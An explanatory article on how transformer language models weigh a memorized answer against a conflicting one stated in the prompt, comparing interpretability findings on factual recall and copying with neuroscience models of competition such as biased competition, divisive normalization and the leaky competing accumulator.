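# Competition between memorized and contextual answers in transformers

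## What is a conflict between answer sources?

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous collection of writing to predict the next piece of a text. When someone asks it a factual question, the answer can come from the model's parameters or from the prompt. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusted, and they hold a good deal of factual knowledge. The prompt is the text the model receives along with the question. Usually the two sources agree, or only one of them offers an answer. A conflict between answer sources arises when they support different answers.

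A *conflict prompt* is any prompt whose text supports one answer while the model's training supports another, such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" The *memory answer* is the one a model gives from its training when the prompt offers no other, in this case Paris. The *context answer* is the one stated in the prompt, in this case Rome.

A model has a memory answer only if it learned the fact. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran 31 models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and on similar prompts about athletes, companies and books. When asked for the same facts with no false statement in the prompt, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters got none of the book authors right. Such a model may well repeat a false author from the prompt, but it has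 no memory answer for the prompt to conflict with. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals, so prompts about capitals are more likely to create a conflict. Researchers usually check for a memory answer by first asking each model the question without any added context and recording its answer, as in *ReCon* (2026).

### How a transformer arrives at one token

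Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token position a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still dissect because it is small and public, the list has 768 entries. In the 32-layer model behind *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) it has 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Following Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, researchers picture the vector at each position as a *residual stream*, a running total to which every layer adds its output:

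x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add, and m(l) is what its MLP adds.

An *attention head* moves information between positions. It gives the current position and each earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and writes a weighted mixture of what it reads there into the current residual stream. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works within a single position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as something like a lookup table: one matrix detects patterns in the vector, and the MLP adds a stored vector for each pattern detected. Because heads can't attend to later positions, only the last position has access to the entire prompt, and the model's prediction comes from there.

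After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an output matrix. This gives one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in GPT-2. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose Rome has a logit of 15 and Paris a logit of 13, and ignore every other token:

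p(Rome) = e^15 / (e^15 + e^13) ≈ 0.88

p(Paris) = e^13 / (e^15 + e^13) ≈ 0.12

Logits of that size are realistic. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tracked a true and a false answer through GPT-2 small and found that both logits rose from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 5 and 3 would give exactly the same two probabilities. The difference between two candidates' logits is the *margin*, here 2 in Rome's favour.

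Unlike probabilities, logits can also be split into contributions from individual components, leaving aside a rescaling step just before the output. This works because the final vector is the sum of everything the heads and MLPs wrote into it, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part and adding the results. A researcher can therefore calculate how much each component raised or lowered the logit for Paris. For example, one head might add 0.8 and one MLP might subtract 0.3.

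### Where Paris comes from

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of factual recall. When a model processes the prompt "The capital of France is", the early layers, mainly through their MLPs, add information associated with France to the vector at the "France" position. Information about the relation, "capital of", then moves to the last position. Finally, attention heads in the later layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the "France" position and write it to the last position, where it raises the logit for "Paris".

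Geva and colleagues reached this account by blocking the last position from attending to the subject tokens over a window of layers and measuring the probability of the right answer. In the middle and upper layers, it fell by as much as 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35% to 45%, but at earlier layers, which is how they inferred the order of the steps. They also applied the model's output matrix to the subject's vector to see which tokens it favoured. For "Iron Man", these included Marvel, Avenger and Stark, none of which appear in the prompt. The last step, extraction by attention, appeared in about 70% of the predictions they examined, so the account does not cover every prediction even in the two models they studied.

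Later, in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and Llama models, but found that the earliest attention layers matter more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. This difference is consistent with *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, in which Nichani, Lee and Bietti proved that a one-layer transformer can store a set of facts in its attention parameters or in its MLP, and can trade one off against the other.

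Recall is also redundant. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, took prompts like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and searched for the smallest set of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer "German". The layers in such a set were often not adjacent, and for most facts at least one other set, deeper in the network, also sufficed. This complicates studying conflicts by *ablation*, which means removing a component's output and measuring how the prediction changes. If the model still gives the memorized answer after one route is removed, it may nevertheless have been using that route before the removal.

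### Where Rome comes from

The textbook explanation of copying from the prompt is simpler. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an *induction head* as an attention head that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. Given a sequence [A][B] … [A], it promotes [B]. The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. At each position, the earlier head records the preceding token. The later head, which is the induction head, attends to the position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

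Given the prompt "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", a transformer can answer "Rome" by matching the final "is" to the earlier "is" and copying the token that came after it. This requires no knowledge of France. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs learned this kind of copying.

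Real models have many such heads. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of these heads, roughly thirty, place at least 0.3 of their attention on the token that induction would pick out, and a few reach 0.98.

However, the question form of the France prompt does not fit the textbook rule, because it ends in "France?" and Rome never followed a question mark. To answer Rome, a model must match more loosely, by similarity or by meaning. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads do this too, with causal evidence in small models and mostly correlational evidence in large ones. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some heads copy token by token, while a separate set copies whole words or names by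 meaning. When they ablated 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and asked for a verbatim copy of a sentence, the model produced a paraphrase. Large models therefore have at least two ways of copying, and an answer from the context may come through either.

### Other conflicts, and why this one matters

In the survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) sort conflicts into three kinds. The France prompt is a *context-memory* conflict. In an *inter-context* conflict, two passages in the prompt disagree, and the model's training may be irrelevant. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 such cases and found that the models still handled them poorly and tended to favor whichever evidence came earlier. In an *intra-memory* conflict, the model's parameters hold inconsistent information, usually because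 the training data contradicted itself, and the answer can change with the wording of the question. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) deliberately created this kind of conflict. They trained models on biographies of invented people, including a thousand people who each had two versions that differed in one detail, such as the university. They then prompted the models with lines like "Niels Cavalli studies at University of".

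Context-memory conflicts have two advantages for studying competition. Researchers already understand the mechanism behind each answer fairly well on its own, and an experimenter can remove the contextual answer by deleting a sentence from the prompt.

It is also the kind that causes practical trouble. Many products use a search engine to find documents and paste them into the model's prompt, to supply facts newer than the training data. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so they still encode the old fact, and Xu and colleagues consider conflicts in such systems inevitable. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model that learned in training that Argentina's men are football world champions, which was true from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. In that case the model should use the newer fact in the prompt. But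 people also plant falsehoods in web pages and prompts, and then the model should rely on its memory, so a fixed preference for either source would be wrong in one of these cases.

Lie detection is a more speculative application. Ferrando and colleagues review experiments in which simple classifiers, trained on a model's internal vectors, predicted whether its statements were true, with the best results from middle and last layers. If a model outputs something false while its parameters support the true answer, the true answer might leave a detectable trace. A model that answers "Rome" to the France prompt is not lying and may only be copying, but the experimenter knows which true answer lost and can look for its trace.

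### More support, or suppression?

An answer can become less probable because the network lowered its logit or because it raised a competitor's, and the output probabilities can be identical in the two cases. In the earlier example, Rome has a logit of 15 and Paris has a logit of 13, which gives Paris a probability of 0.12. If a change to the prompt raises Rome to 17 and leaves Paris at 13, the probability of Paris falls to about 0.02. It falls to the same value if Rome stays at 15 and Paris drops to 11.

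The word "competition" can mean two different things. Ortu and colleagues use it for the contest between recall and copying, and ask which comes to dominate the final prediction. In that sense any two answers compete, since softmax makes probabilities add up to one. Neuroscientists usually mean something stronger, as in the theory of biased competition, where stimuli compete for the response of the same neurons. In *mutual inhibition*, activity for each option directly lowers activity for the other. In the rival account, *independent accumulation*, support for each option adds up without being lowered by the other, and the option with the larger total wins.

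In ordinary recall, a model can reach the right answer by adding together the outputs of different heads. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examines prompts of the form "[athlete] plays the sport of" and finds some heads that read the athlete's name and promote things associated with that person, and others that read the relation and promote sports in general, right or wrong. Basketball can come out on top for LeBron James because both kinds of head promote it, without any head having to suppress tennis.

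The accounts are harder to tell apart when a logit does fall. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, compared prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" (Real Madrid) and the same line with 2020 (Juventus). They took the vector at the end of the player's name from a run with one year and substituted it into a run with the other. The logit of the club matching the inserted vector's year rose and that of the club matching the prompt's year fell, while the logits of the player's other clubs barely changed. The drop could mean that one answer suppressed the other, but the swap also removed the vector that had been supporting the club matching the prompt's year, and losing that support would produce the same drop.

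The question is therefore whether a larger contribution from the prompt to Rome's logit causes some part of the network to lower Paris's logit, or whether Paris's logit keeps its full contribution from memory and ends up smaller than Rome's.

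## What do neuroscience models of competition say?

Neuroscientists who study vision faced the question of whether a response weakens from lost support or from suppression long before language models existed. A neuron in the visual cortex signals by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. Its firing rate depends on what appears in its *receptive field*, the part of the visual field that can affect it. Most neurons fire faster for some things than for others, so one may respond strongly to a green bar and weakly to a yellow one. An experimenter can show a monkey the green bar, add the yellow one, and see whether the neuron fires more slowly. Since the green bar is still on the screen, lost support can't explain a drop in the firing rate.

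### Biased competition

Desimone and Duncan (1995), in *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, set out *biased competition*, the theory that most of this work refers to. They began with a task in which people glimpse a display of letters and report only the black ones. Each extra black letter makes the others harder to report, but extra white letters make hardly any difference. People therefore have a limited capacity, but they can keep irrelevant objects from using it up. Desimone and Duncan proposed that objects compete for processing at several points between the eye and the response, and that the demands of the task influence which ones win.

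In the theory, receptive fields are the scarce resource. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, a typical receptive field near the center of gaze spans about 0.2 degrees. It spans about 3 degrees in area V4, further along the pathway for recognizing objects, and 25 degrees in part of the inferior temporal cortex, near the end of that pathway. Several objects often fall inside a field that large, and the neuron responds to them all with a single firing rate. If a neuron adds up color over its whole field, one red object, two yellow ones or three green ones might all produce the same rate.

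Some of the bias comes from the stimulus. Bright, moving or new objects have an advantage, as does the odd one out in a uniform display. The rest comes from the task. Desimone and Duncan suggested that the brain holds a short-term description of the target, an "attentional template", which favors whatever matches it. But long experience can override the task. People notice their own name in a noisy room, and in the Stroop task they struggle to ignore what a word says when they only need to name the color of its ink.

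One of the experiments they reviewed tracked this competition over time. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to look at the matching picture when two appeared side by side. Researchers recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex that responded strongly to one of the two pictures and weakly to the other. At first these neurons fired whenever the picture they were tuned to appeared, whether or not it was the target. Within 200 milliseconds, the neurons tuned to the wrong picture had gone quiet, about 100 milliseconds before the monkey moved its eyes. The bias toward the target was already visible during the wait, when neurons tuned to it fired faster than the others even though no picture was on the screen.

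If attention works by settling a competition between objects, it should matter less when they don't compete. In an earlier study by Moran and Desimone, V4 neurons responded mainly to the attended object when two objects were inside their receptive field. When one of the objects was outside the field, attention had no effect on the response.

Brain damage also provides evidence of competition. Patients with damage on one side of the brain often ignore objects on the opposite side of space, especially when something on the intact side competes for attention. In monkeys with damage to one parietal lobe, a second lesion in the other hemisphere corrected the resulting bias in eye movements. This suggests that the first lesion put one side at a competitive disadvantage and the second restored the balance, because more damage would be unlikely to help if the first lesion had simply destroyed an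 ability.

Desimone and Duncan wrote that the synaptic mechanisms behind this were unknown, and that the data were not enough to tell whether the circuits switch off some of a neuron's inputs or some of the neurons themselves.

### What one neuron does with two stimuli

Suppose a neuron fires 50 spikes per second for one bar and 10 for another. If it simply added its inputs, it would fire about 60 when both bars appeared together. According to the results of Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone (1999), in *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4*, it is more likely to fire about 30, the average of the two rates. Attention changes the weights in this average. If the attended bar counts three times as much as the other, the rates become

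attending to the first bar: (3 × 50 + 1 × 10) / 4 = 40

attending to the second bar: (1 × 50 + 3 × 10) / 4 = 20

The round numbers above are for illustration, but the real ones look similar. In their first experiment, Reynolds and colleagues recorded from 18 neurons in V4 while a monkey looked at a central spot and attended to nothing in particular. They showed each neuron a fixed reference bar, 16 different probe bars, and the reference together with each probe. One neuron fired 11.8 spikes per second for the reference, a vertical green bar. A yellow probe produced 4.5 on its own, but adding it to the reference cut the response by more than half, to 5.3. Adding a different green bar, which produced 17.8 on its own, raised the response to 13.8.

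To summarize all 16 pairs, they fitted a line equivalent to

pair = w × probe + (1 − w) × reference

where w is the weight of the probe. For this neuron, w was 0.67. The fit is approximate: it gives about 6.9 spikes per second for the yellow pair, against the measured 5.3. Across the 18 neurons, w lay between 0 and 1 in all but two, and in those two it was not distinguishable from 0. The weight of a stimulus was also partly separate from how strongly it excited the neuron. The reference excited this neuron more than 13 of the 16 probes did, but had only half the weight of a probe in the average.

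Their second experiment added attention. Three monkeys watched one location for a diamond-shaped target while two bars, the reference and the probe, appeared in a neuron's receptive field. When the monkeys attended to the probe, it had 83% of the weight in V4 and 69% in V2, an earlier area. When they attended to the reference, it had 79% in V4 and 76% in V2. A ratio of three to one is therefore realistic, though these figures cover only the bar pairs for which attention made a significant difference, fewer than half of the total. Attention reduced the unattended bar's influence but rarely eliminated it. Across all pairs in V4, the probe's weight went from 34% when the monkeys attended to the reference to 74% when they attended to the probe.

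Reynolds and colleagues also built a small circuit that behaves this way. Each stimulus activates a population of input neurons, and each population sends both excitation and inhibition to the recorded neuron, which settles at

rate = maximum × excitation / (decay + excitation + inhibition)

The figures of 50, 10 and 30 follow from this formula with a maximum of 100 and, for simplicity, a decay term of zero. The first bar sends 0.5 units of excitation and 0.5 of inhibition, and the second sends 0.1 and 0.9. Alone, they produce rates of 50 and 10. Together they send 0.6 units of excitation and 1.4 of inhibition, so the rate is 100 × 0.6 / 2 = 30. Attention multiplies both signals from the attended bar. Tripling the first bar's signals gives 100 × 1.6 / 4 = 40, and tripling the second bar's gives 100 × 0.8 / 4 = 20.

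The formula also accounts for the weak effect of attention on a single stimulus. With one bar and no decay, the factor of three cancels out and the rate does not change. With some decay, attention raises the rate by an average of 17.5% in the simulations.

In this circuit, the two input populations compete only for influence over the neuron they both feed, and never inhibit each other. The weighted average is therefore good evidence that a second stimulus can reduce a response, but weak evidence that the populations representing the stimuli inhibit each other. Reynolds and colleagues did not offer their circuit as a description of the brain's wiring, and noted that models with inhibition between neighboring neurons were still possible.

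### Normalization as the mechanism

In *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, Lee and Maunsell (2009) thought biased competition described the effects of attention well but gave "little insight into the mechanisms". They proposed *divisive normalization* as the mechanism, in which each neuron's response is divided by the summed activity of a large group of neurons. Vision researchers had already used it to explain results unrelated to attention. For example, a V1 neuron that responds to vertical stripes fires less when horizontal stripes appear on top of them, even if the horizontal stripes excite it slightly on their own. This is because the horizontal stripes activate other neurons in the group, which increases the divisor.

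Leaving out an exponent, their model for two stimuli is

R = (N1 × D1 + N2 × D2) / (N1 + N2)

D1 and D2 are the direct inputs from the two stimuli, and each depends on how well its stimulus matches the neuron's preference. N1 and N2 are the normalization terms, which depend on contrast, or how much each stimulus stands out from the background. Attention to a stimulus raises its N but does not change its D. With direct inputs of 50 and 10, the neuron's response is 30 when the N terms are equal and 40 when N1 is tripled.

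Lee and Maunsell argue that this is a mechanism because the division is already needed to explain how neurons respond to several stimuli when attention is elsewhere. Attention then only has to adjust one term. The model also reproduces attention's larger effect when two stimuli are in the receptive field. In their simulation, moving attention between the two changed the response about six times as much as moving it to or from a single preferred stimulus. One known failure is that attention in the model doesn't affect a neuron's spontaneous firing, whereas in experiments it often does.

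Their criticism is fair to the 1995 theory, as its authors acknowledged, but less fair to the 1999 circuit, which already performs division. Reynolds and colleagues took the circuit's equation from Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1970s. *Binocular fusion and invariant category learning due to predictive remapping* explains that cells obeying equations of this type automatically compute divisive normalization when they are wired to excite near targets and inhibit more distant ones.

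John Reynolds and David Heeger published another version in 2009, which researchers still use. *Dynamic representation of sound locations during task engagement in marmoset auditory cortex* (2025), for instance, applies a model of this type to hearing. For two options that share one divisor, it reduces to

R1 = A1 × E1 / (σ + A1 × E1 + A2 × E2)

and the same for R2 with the labels swapped. E is the drive from the stimulus, A is the boost from attention, and σ is a constant that keeps the divisor above zero. Suppose both drives are 1 and σ is negligible. Without attention, each response is 1/2. If attention triples A1, then R1 rises to 3/4 and R2 falls to 1/4. Nothing inhibited the second option in particular. As *Are neuronal mechanisms of attention universal across human sensory and motor brain maps?* describes the model, attention suppresses only by amplifying, because a stronger signal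 for one stimulus enlarges the divisor for the rest.

A shared divisor scales both responses by the same factor, so it can lower the weaker response but can't change which one is larger. Softmax also preserves the order of its inputs.

Ray, Ni and Maunsell (2013), in *Strength of Gamma Rhythm Depends on Normalization*, measured the drop directly in 96 neurons in MT, an area that responds to motion. The baseline was each neuron's response to a pattern moving in its preferred direction. Adding a pattern that moved in the opposite direction, which hardly excites these neurons, reduced firing by 28.6%. The reduction was 37.1% when the monkeys attended to the added pattern and 3.3% when they attended to the preferred one. Because the preferred pattern stayed on the screen at full contrast throughout, a loss of support cannot explain the drop, as it might have in the football experiment by Niwa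 and colleagues.

### Neurons that alternate

All these rates are averages over many trials, so a neuron with an average of 30 may never have fired at 30. It could have fired at 50 in half the trials and at 10 in the other half. If attention made it respond to the first bar in three quarters of the trials, the average would be 40, as the weighted average predicts.

Li, Kozyrev and colleagues (2016), in *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli*, tested this possibility on 109 MT neurons from two monkeys. They fitted two models to the timing of spikes in individual trials. In one, the neuron's rate was a weighted average of its rates for the two stimuli. In the other, the neuron responded in each trial as if only one of the stimuli were present, and the weights set the probability that it responded to each stimulus. Taking all the neurons together, the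 second model fitted much better.

The result is less clear for single neurons. Many did not favor either model, and a few accounted for much of the difference. Neither model fitted perfectly. Li and colleagues recorded at most two neurons at a time, and most of their 25 pairs were only weakly correlated, so their data can't show whether neighboring neurons switch together. If each neuron switches on its own, the population may still represent both stimuli at once.

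The same problem can arise with language models. Suppose the margin between Rome and Paris averages zero over a thousand conflict prompts. The two answers may have been nearly tied on every prompt, or the model may have strongly favored Rome on half of them and Paris on the other half. We need the margins on individual prompts to distinguish these cases.

### The leaky competing accumulator

The models so far describe the response to a steady pair of stimuli. Models of decision-making also describe how activity for each option builds up until one of them wins. Marius Usher and James McClelland (2001), in *The Time Course of Perceptual Choice*, proposed the *leaky competing accumulator*, which puts mutual inhibition into two equations:

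dx1/dt = I1 − k × x1 − w × x2

dx2/dt = I2 − k × x2 − w × x1

Here x1 and x2 are the activities for the two options, and dx1/dt is the rate at which x1 changes. I1 and I2 are the inputs, or the evidence for each option. The leak, k, makes activity decay, and w is how strongly each option inhibits the other. Activity can't go below zero, because neurons can't fire at a negative rate. These equations omit the full model's random noise.

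In the table, I1 = 1.2, I2 = 1.0 and k = 0.2, and both activities start at zero. The middle column shows how the outcome depends on w. The last column shows the outcome when option 2 receives an extra input of 0.3 from the start, as it might from attention.

| Inhibition (w) | Final (x1, x2) | Final (x1, x2) with 0.3 added to I2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6, 5) | (6, 6.5) |
| 0.1 | (4.67, 2.67) | (3.67, 4.67) |
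| 0.4 | (6, 0) | (0, 6.5) |

Without inhibition, the options don't affect each other, and each activity rises until the leak balances the input, at 1.2 / 0.2 = 6 for option 1 and 1.0 / 0.2 = 5 for option 2. With weak inhibition, both activities end up lower, but the gap between them doubles from 1 to 2. With strong inhibition, the outcome is *winner-take-all*, and option 2 ends at zero even though its input is five sixths as large as option 1's.

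The path to that last outcome resembles what the neurons in the inferior temporal cortex did. With w = 0.4, both activities rise at first. Option 2 peaks at about 1.1 after 3 units of time, then falls, and reaches zero at about 7.7. The input to option 2 never changes, so its activity falls only because option 1's rises.

Strong inhibition also makes the outcome depend on history. At w = 0.4, with the original inputs, the system has a second stable state at (0, 5), where option 2 wins despite its weaker input. The system reaches this state if option 2 has a large enough head start, for example with x2 starting at 1.5 and x1 at 0. Without inhibition, the same head start fades and the system still ends at (6, 5). Once the system has settled at (6, 0), new evidence for option 2 has no effect unless it raises that option's input above 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, twice the winner's input.

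Turova and Rolls (2019), in *Analysis of Biased Competition and Cooperation for Attention in the Cerebral Cortex*, used similar equations to connect this kind of model to biased competition. Their network has two nodes in a lower visual area and two in a higher one, and the nodes within each area inhibit each other. The option with the stronger input normally wins. They added a top-down signal to the higher node of the weaker option and derived the critical value above which that option wins. This value varies linearly with the other inputs. The connections from the higher area back to the lower one are weaker than the forward connections, so that expectations can bias the competition without overriding the visual input.

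Other simulated networks differ in their wiring but behave in much the same way. Deco and Thiele (2009) reviewed several in *Attention* and found that they all amplify a slight extra input to one population of neurons and partly suppress the other populations.

### Independent accumulation

Independent accumulation models have no inhibition between options. The response is the first option to reach a threshold, or the one with the most support when time runs out. Setting w to zero in the equations above gives a leaky version. Setting k to zero as well gives a pure race, in which each total keeps growing.

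The two accounts are hard to tell apart in human experiments. Psychologists usually observe only which option a person chose and how long they took, and both kinds of model have enough adjustable parameters to match such data. *The Simplest Complete Model of Choice Response Time* (Scott Brown and Andrew Heathcote, 2008) successfully fitted data from five published experiments using accumulators with no leak and no inhibition. A good fit to behavior from a model with inhibition is therefore not evidence that the options inhibit each other.

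The accounts do make different predictions when an experimenter changes the input to one option and holds the other fixed. Suppose a response occurs when an option's activity reaches 5, with I1 = 1.2 and k = 0.2 as before. Without inhibition, option 1 takes about 9 units of time to reach 5, whether I2 is 0.5 or 1.0. With w = 0.4, it takes about 9 when I2 is 0.5 and about 12 when I2 is 1.0, because a stronger rival inhibits it for longer. In *Disentangling Decision Models*, Andrei Teodorescu and Marius Usher (2013) ran experiments using such contrasts and concluded that human decisions are competitive. They also found that the competition probably happens late, between responses, rather than early, between inputs.

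Researchers who study a transformer don't have to rely on choices and response times. They can read the activity for each answer at every layer, as they could if every neuron in the monkey's brain had an electrode in it. That makes the following predictions of the leaky competing accumulator testable:

1. The loser's activity falls as the winner's rises, even though the loser's own input hasn't changed. Independent accumulation does not share this prediction. Normalization does, so a fall alone can't show that the options inhibit each other directly. In the France prompt, adding the sentence about Rome should lower the logit for Paris, and not just its probability.

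2. A small bias can reverse the result. Independent accumulation shares this prediction whenever the two inputs are close, as the table's first row shows. The accounts differ in the size of the swing. The same bias of 0.3 moves the margin from 1 to −0.5 without inhibition, and from 6 to −6.5 with strong inhibition.

3. Close contests take longer. Independent accumulation shares this one if the response has to wait until one option leads by a certain margin. If the response comes as soon as either option reaches a fixed threshold, a stronger rival does not slow the winner down. A transformer always runs through the same number of layers, so the nearest equivalent of a slow decision is a late layer at which one answer finally pulls ahead.

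4. The state settles and resists small disturbances. Independent accumulation shares this only if it is leaky, since a pure race never forgets a push. Even then, a leaky system without inhibition returns to the same state after any temporary push, however large. With strong inhibition, a small push fades, but a large enough one hands the win to the other option, which keeps it after the push has ended.

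## Where in a transformer could answers compete?

The equations of the leaky competing accumulator explicitly include inhibition. Transformers were not designed with inhibition between answers, but several of their steps divide one quantity by a total, as visual neurons seem to do, and their later layers can learn to subtract what earlier layers added. Only some of these mechanisms can lower the logit of a losing answer.

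### Attention

Each attention head gives every position it can see a score, s, and then uses softmax to turn the scores into weights. The general form of divisive normalization looks much the same:

softmax: weight of position 1 = e^s1 / (e^s1 + e^s2 + …)

normalization: response of neuron 1 = E1^n / (σ^n + E1^n + E2^n + …)

As before, E is a neuron's drive and σ is a constant; n is the exponent. Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2026) compare the two in *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* and call softmax attention "a special case of neural competition".

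The main difference is that the brain model raises the input to a power n, usually between about 2 and 4, whereas softmax raises e to the power of the score. The brain model therefore depends on the ratio between inputs, and softmax depends on the difference. With n = 2 and a negligible σ, inputs of 2 and 1 produce responses of 0.8 and 0.2 in the brain model, while inputs of 12 and 11 produce 0.54 and 0.46. Softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27 for both pairs. The formulas agree exactly if σ is zero and each score equals n times the logarithm of the input. Varma (2026) notes in *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* that only raising the input to a power has direct support from recordings of neurons.

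σ matters as well. A faint stimulus produces a weak response because σ makes up most of the divisor. Softmax has no such term, so a head's weights add up to one even when nothing in the prompt is relevant.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the exponential or the division in softmax matters more. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, replacing the exponential with a slower-growing function, log(1 + e^x), but keeping the division. These models did slightly better than the standard one on texts of the length used in training, and clearly better on longer texts. The division, which softmax shares with the brain model, therefore seems to matter more than the exponential.

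Others have drawn the same comparison. In *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, Yang and Wang (2020) write that attention in machine learning and attention in neuroscience models are "very closely related", since both multiply signals by weights that depend on how well each one matches a target. Varma argues that the brain could use divisive normalization to approximate a softmax when picking one speech sound or letter from many. All of these comparisons are about softmax and don't extend to competition between a remembered answer and a stated one inside a language model.

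In attention, the competitors are token positions within one head. For two positions, the head writes

output = (e^s1 × v1 + e^s2 × v2) / (e^s1 + e^s2)

where v1 is what it would write if it attended only to position 1. This is Lee and Maunsell's equation for a neuron with two stimuli, with e^s in place of N and v in place of D. Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit for Paris when it attends only to "France", and 4 to the logit for Rome when it attends only to "Rome". If Rome is not in the prompt, Paris gets the full 4. If both words are there and have equal scores, each answer gets 2. The logit for Paris has fallen by 2, but only because the head divided its attention. Nothing wrote against Paris.

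Two answers compete for attention only when the same head carries both. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer work in parallel, each with its own softmax. If one head extracts "Paris" from "France" and another copies "Rome", the copying head takes no attention away from the first.

### The final softmax

Softmax is applied again after the last layer, where it divides each candidate token's exponentiated logit by the same sum. Raising only the logit for Rome therefore lowers the probability of Paris. But the network has already computed the logits by then, so softmax can't lower them or change which one is largest.

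Suppose a prompt without the false sentence gives Paris a logit of 13 and Rome a logit of 8. If we ignore other tokens, Paris has a probability of 0.99. The table shows three ways the false sentence could reduce that probability to 0.12.

| Effect of the false sentence | Paris logit | Rome logit | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises both answers | 14 | 16 | 0.12 |
| Raises only Rome | 13 | 15 | 0.12 |
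| Raises Rome and lowers Paris | 10 | 12 | 0.12 |

In the first row, the logit for Paris rises, yet its probability falls sharply. A fall in probability is therefore not evidence of suppression. The margin between the two logits doesn't reveal suppression either, since Rome leads by 2 in every row. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns more generally that a difference between two logits can't reveal a component that affects both equally.

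Probabilities can also hide suppression. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22 if the other logits stay the same. If Paris starts at 99.9999%, a component could therefore reduce its logit by 9 and lower its probability by less than one percentage point. Suppression can also be hidden at low probabilities. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which examines how models answer multiple-choice questions, points out that a component can push an option's logit well below the average, yet after softmax both the option and the average token have probabilities near zero.

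We therefore need to look at the logit of each answer separately. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a raw logit means little without a baseline. If every logit drops by 2, the probability of Paris doesn't change. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses the mean of all the logits as the baseline and subtracts it from each logit, which gives *centered* logits.

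The mean has to cover the whole vocabulary. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the correct answer's logit with the mean of the four options in a multiple-choice question. This suits its aim of finding components that help the right answer by lowering the wrong ones, but it would mislead in a test for suppression. If Rome's logit rises by 8 while those of Paris and the other two options stay the same, the mean rises by 2, and Paris appears to have dropped by 2. Over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same change moves the mean by less than 0.0002.

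### The residual stream

The residual stream does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer writes there persists unless a later layer deletes it, which a component can do by reading the information and writing its negative. They saw hints of this in real models. Some MLP neurons had output weights nearly opposite to their input weights, and some heads attended mainly to the current token and wrote something like its negative. They suggested that these components free up space in the stream, though they might also delete information only under certain conditions.

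The accumulator equations can describe what this would mean for two answers. Let x1(l) be the support for answer 1 in the residual stream after layer l, and x2(l) the support for its rival. Then

x1(l) = x1(l−1) + I1(l) − k(l) × x1(l−1) − w(l) × x2(l−1)

I1(l) is the new support that layer l adds, from the prompt or from the model's parameters. The residual stream by itself provides only a pure race, in which k and w are zero. A leak requires a component that reads Paris and writes against Paris. Inhibition requires a component that reads Rome and writes against Paris, or one that writes against Paris only when Rome is also present. Training has to produce these components because the architecture doesn't supply them.

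A transformer's architecture allows answers to compete directly. Its weights can be positive or negative, so one component can raise the logit of "Rome" and lower that of "Paris" with the same output vector. Attention weights are never negative, but a head can still attend to "Rome" and lower its logit, because the matrix that converts what the head reads into what it writes can reverse the sign. By contrast, most biological neurons either excite or inhibit all their targets, so excitatory neurons can suppress other neurons only through inhibitory ones.

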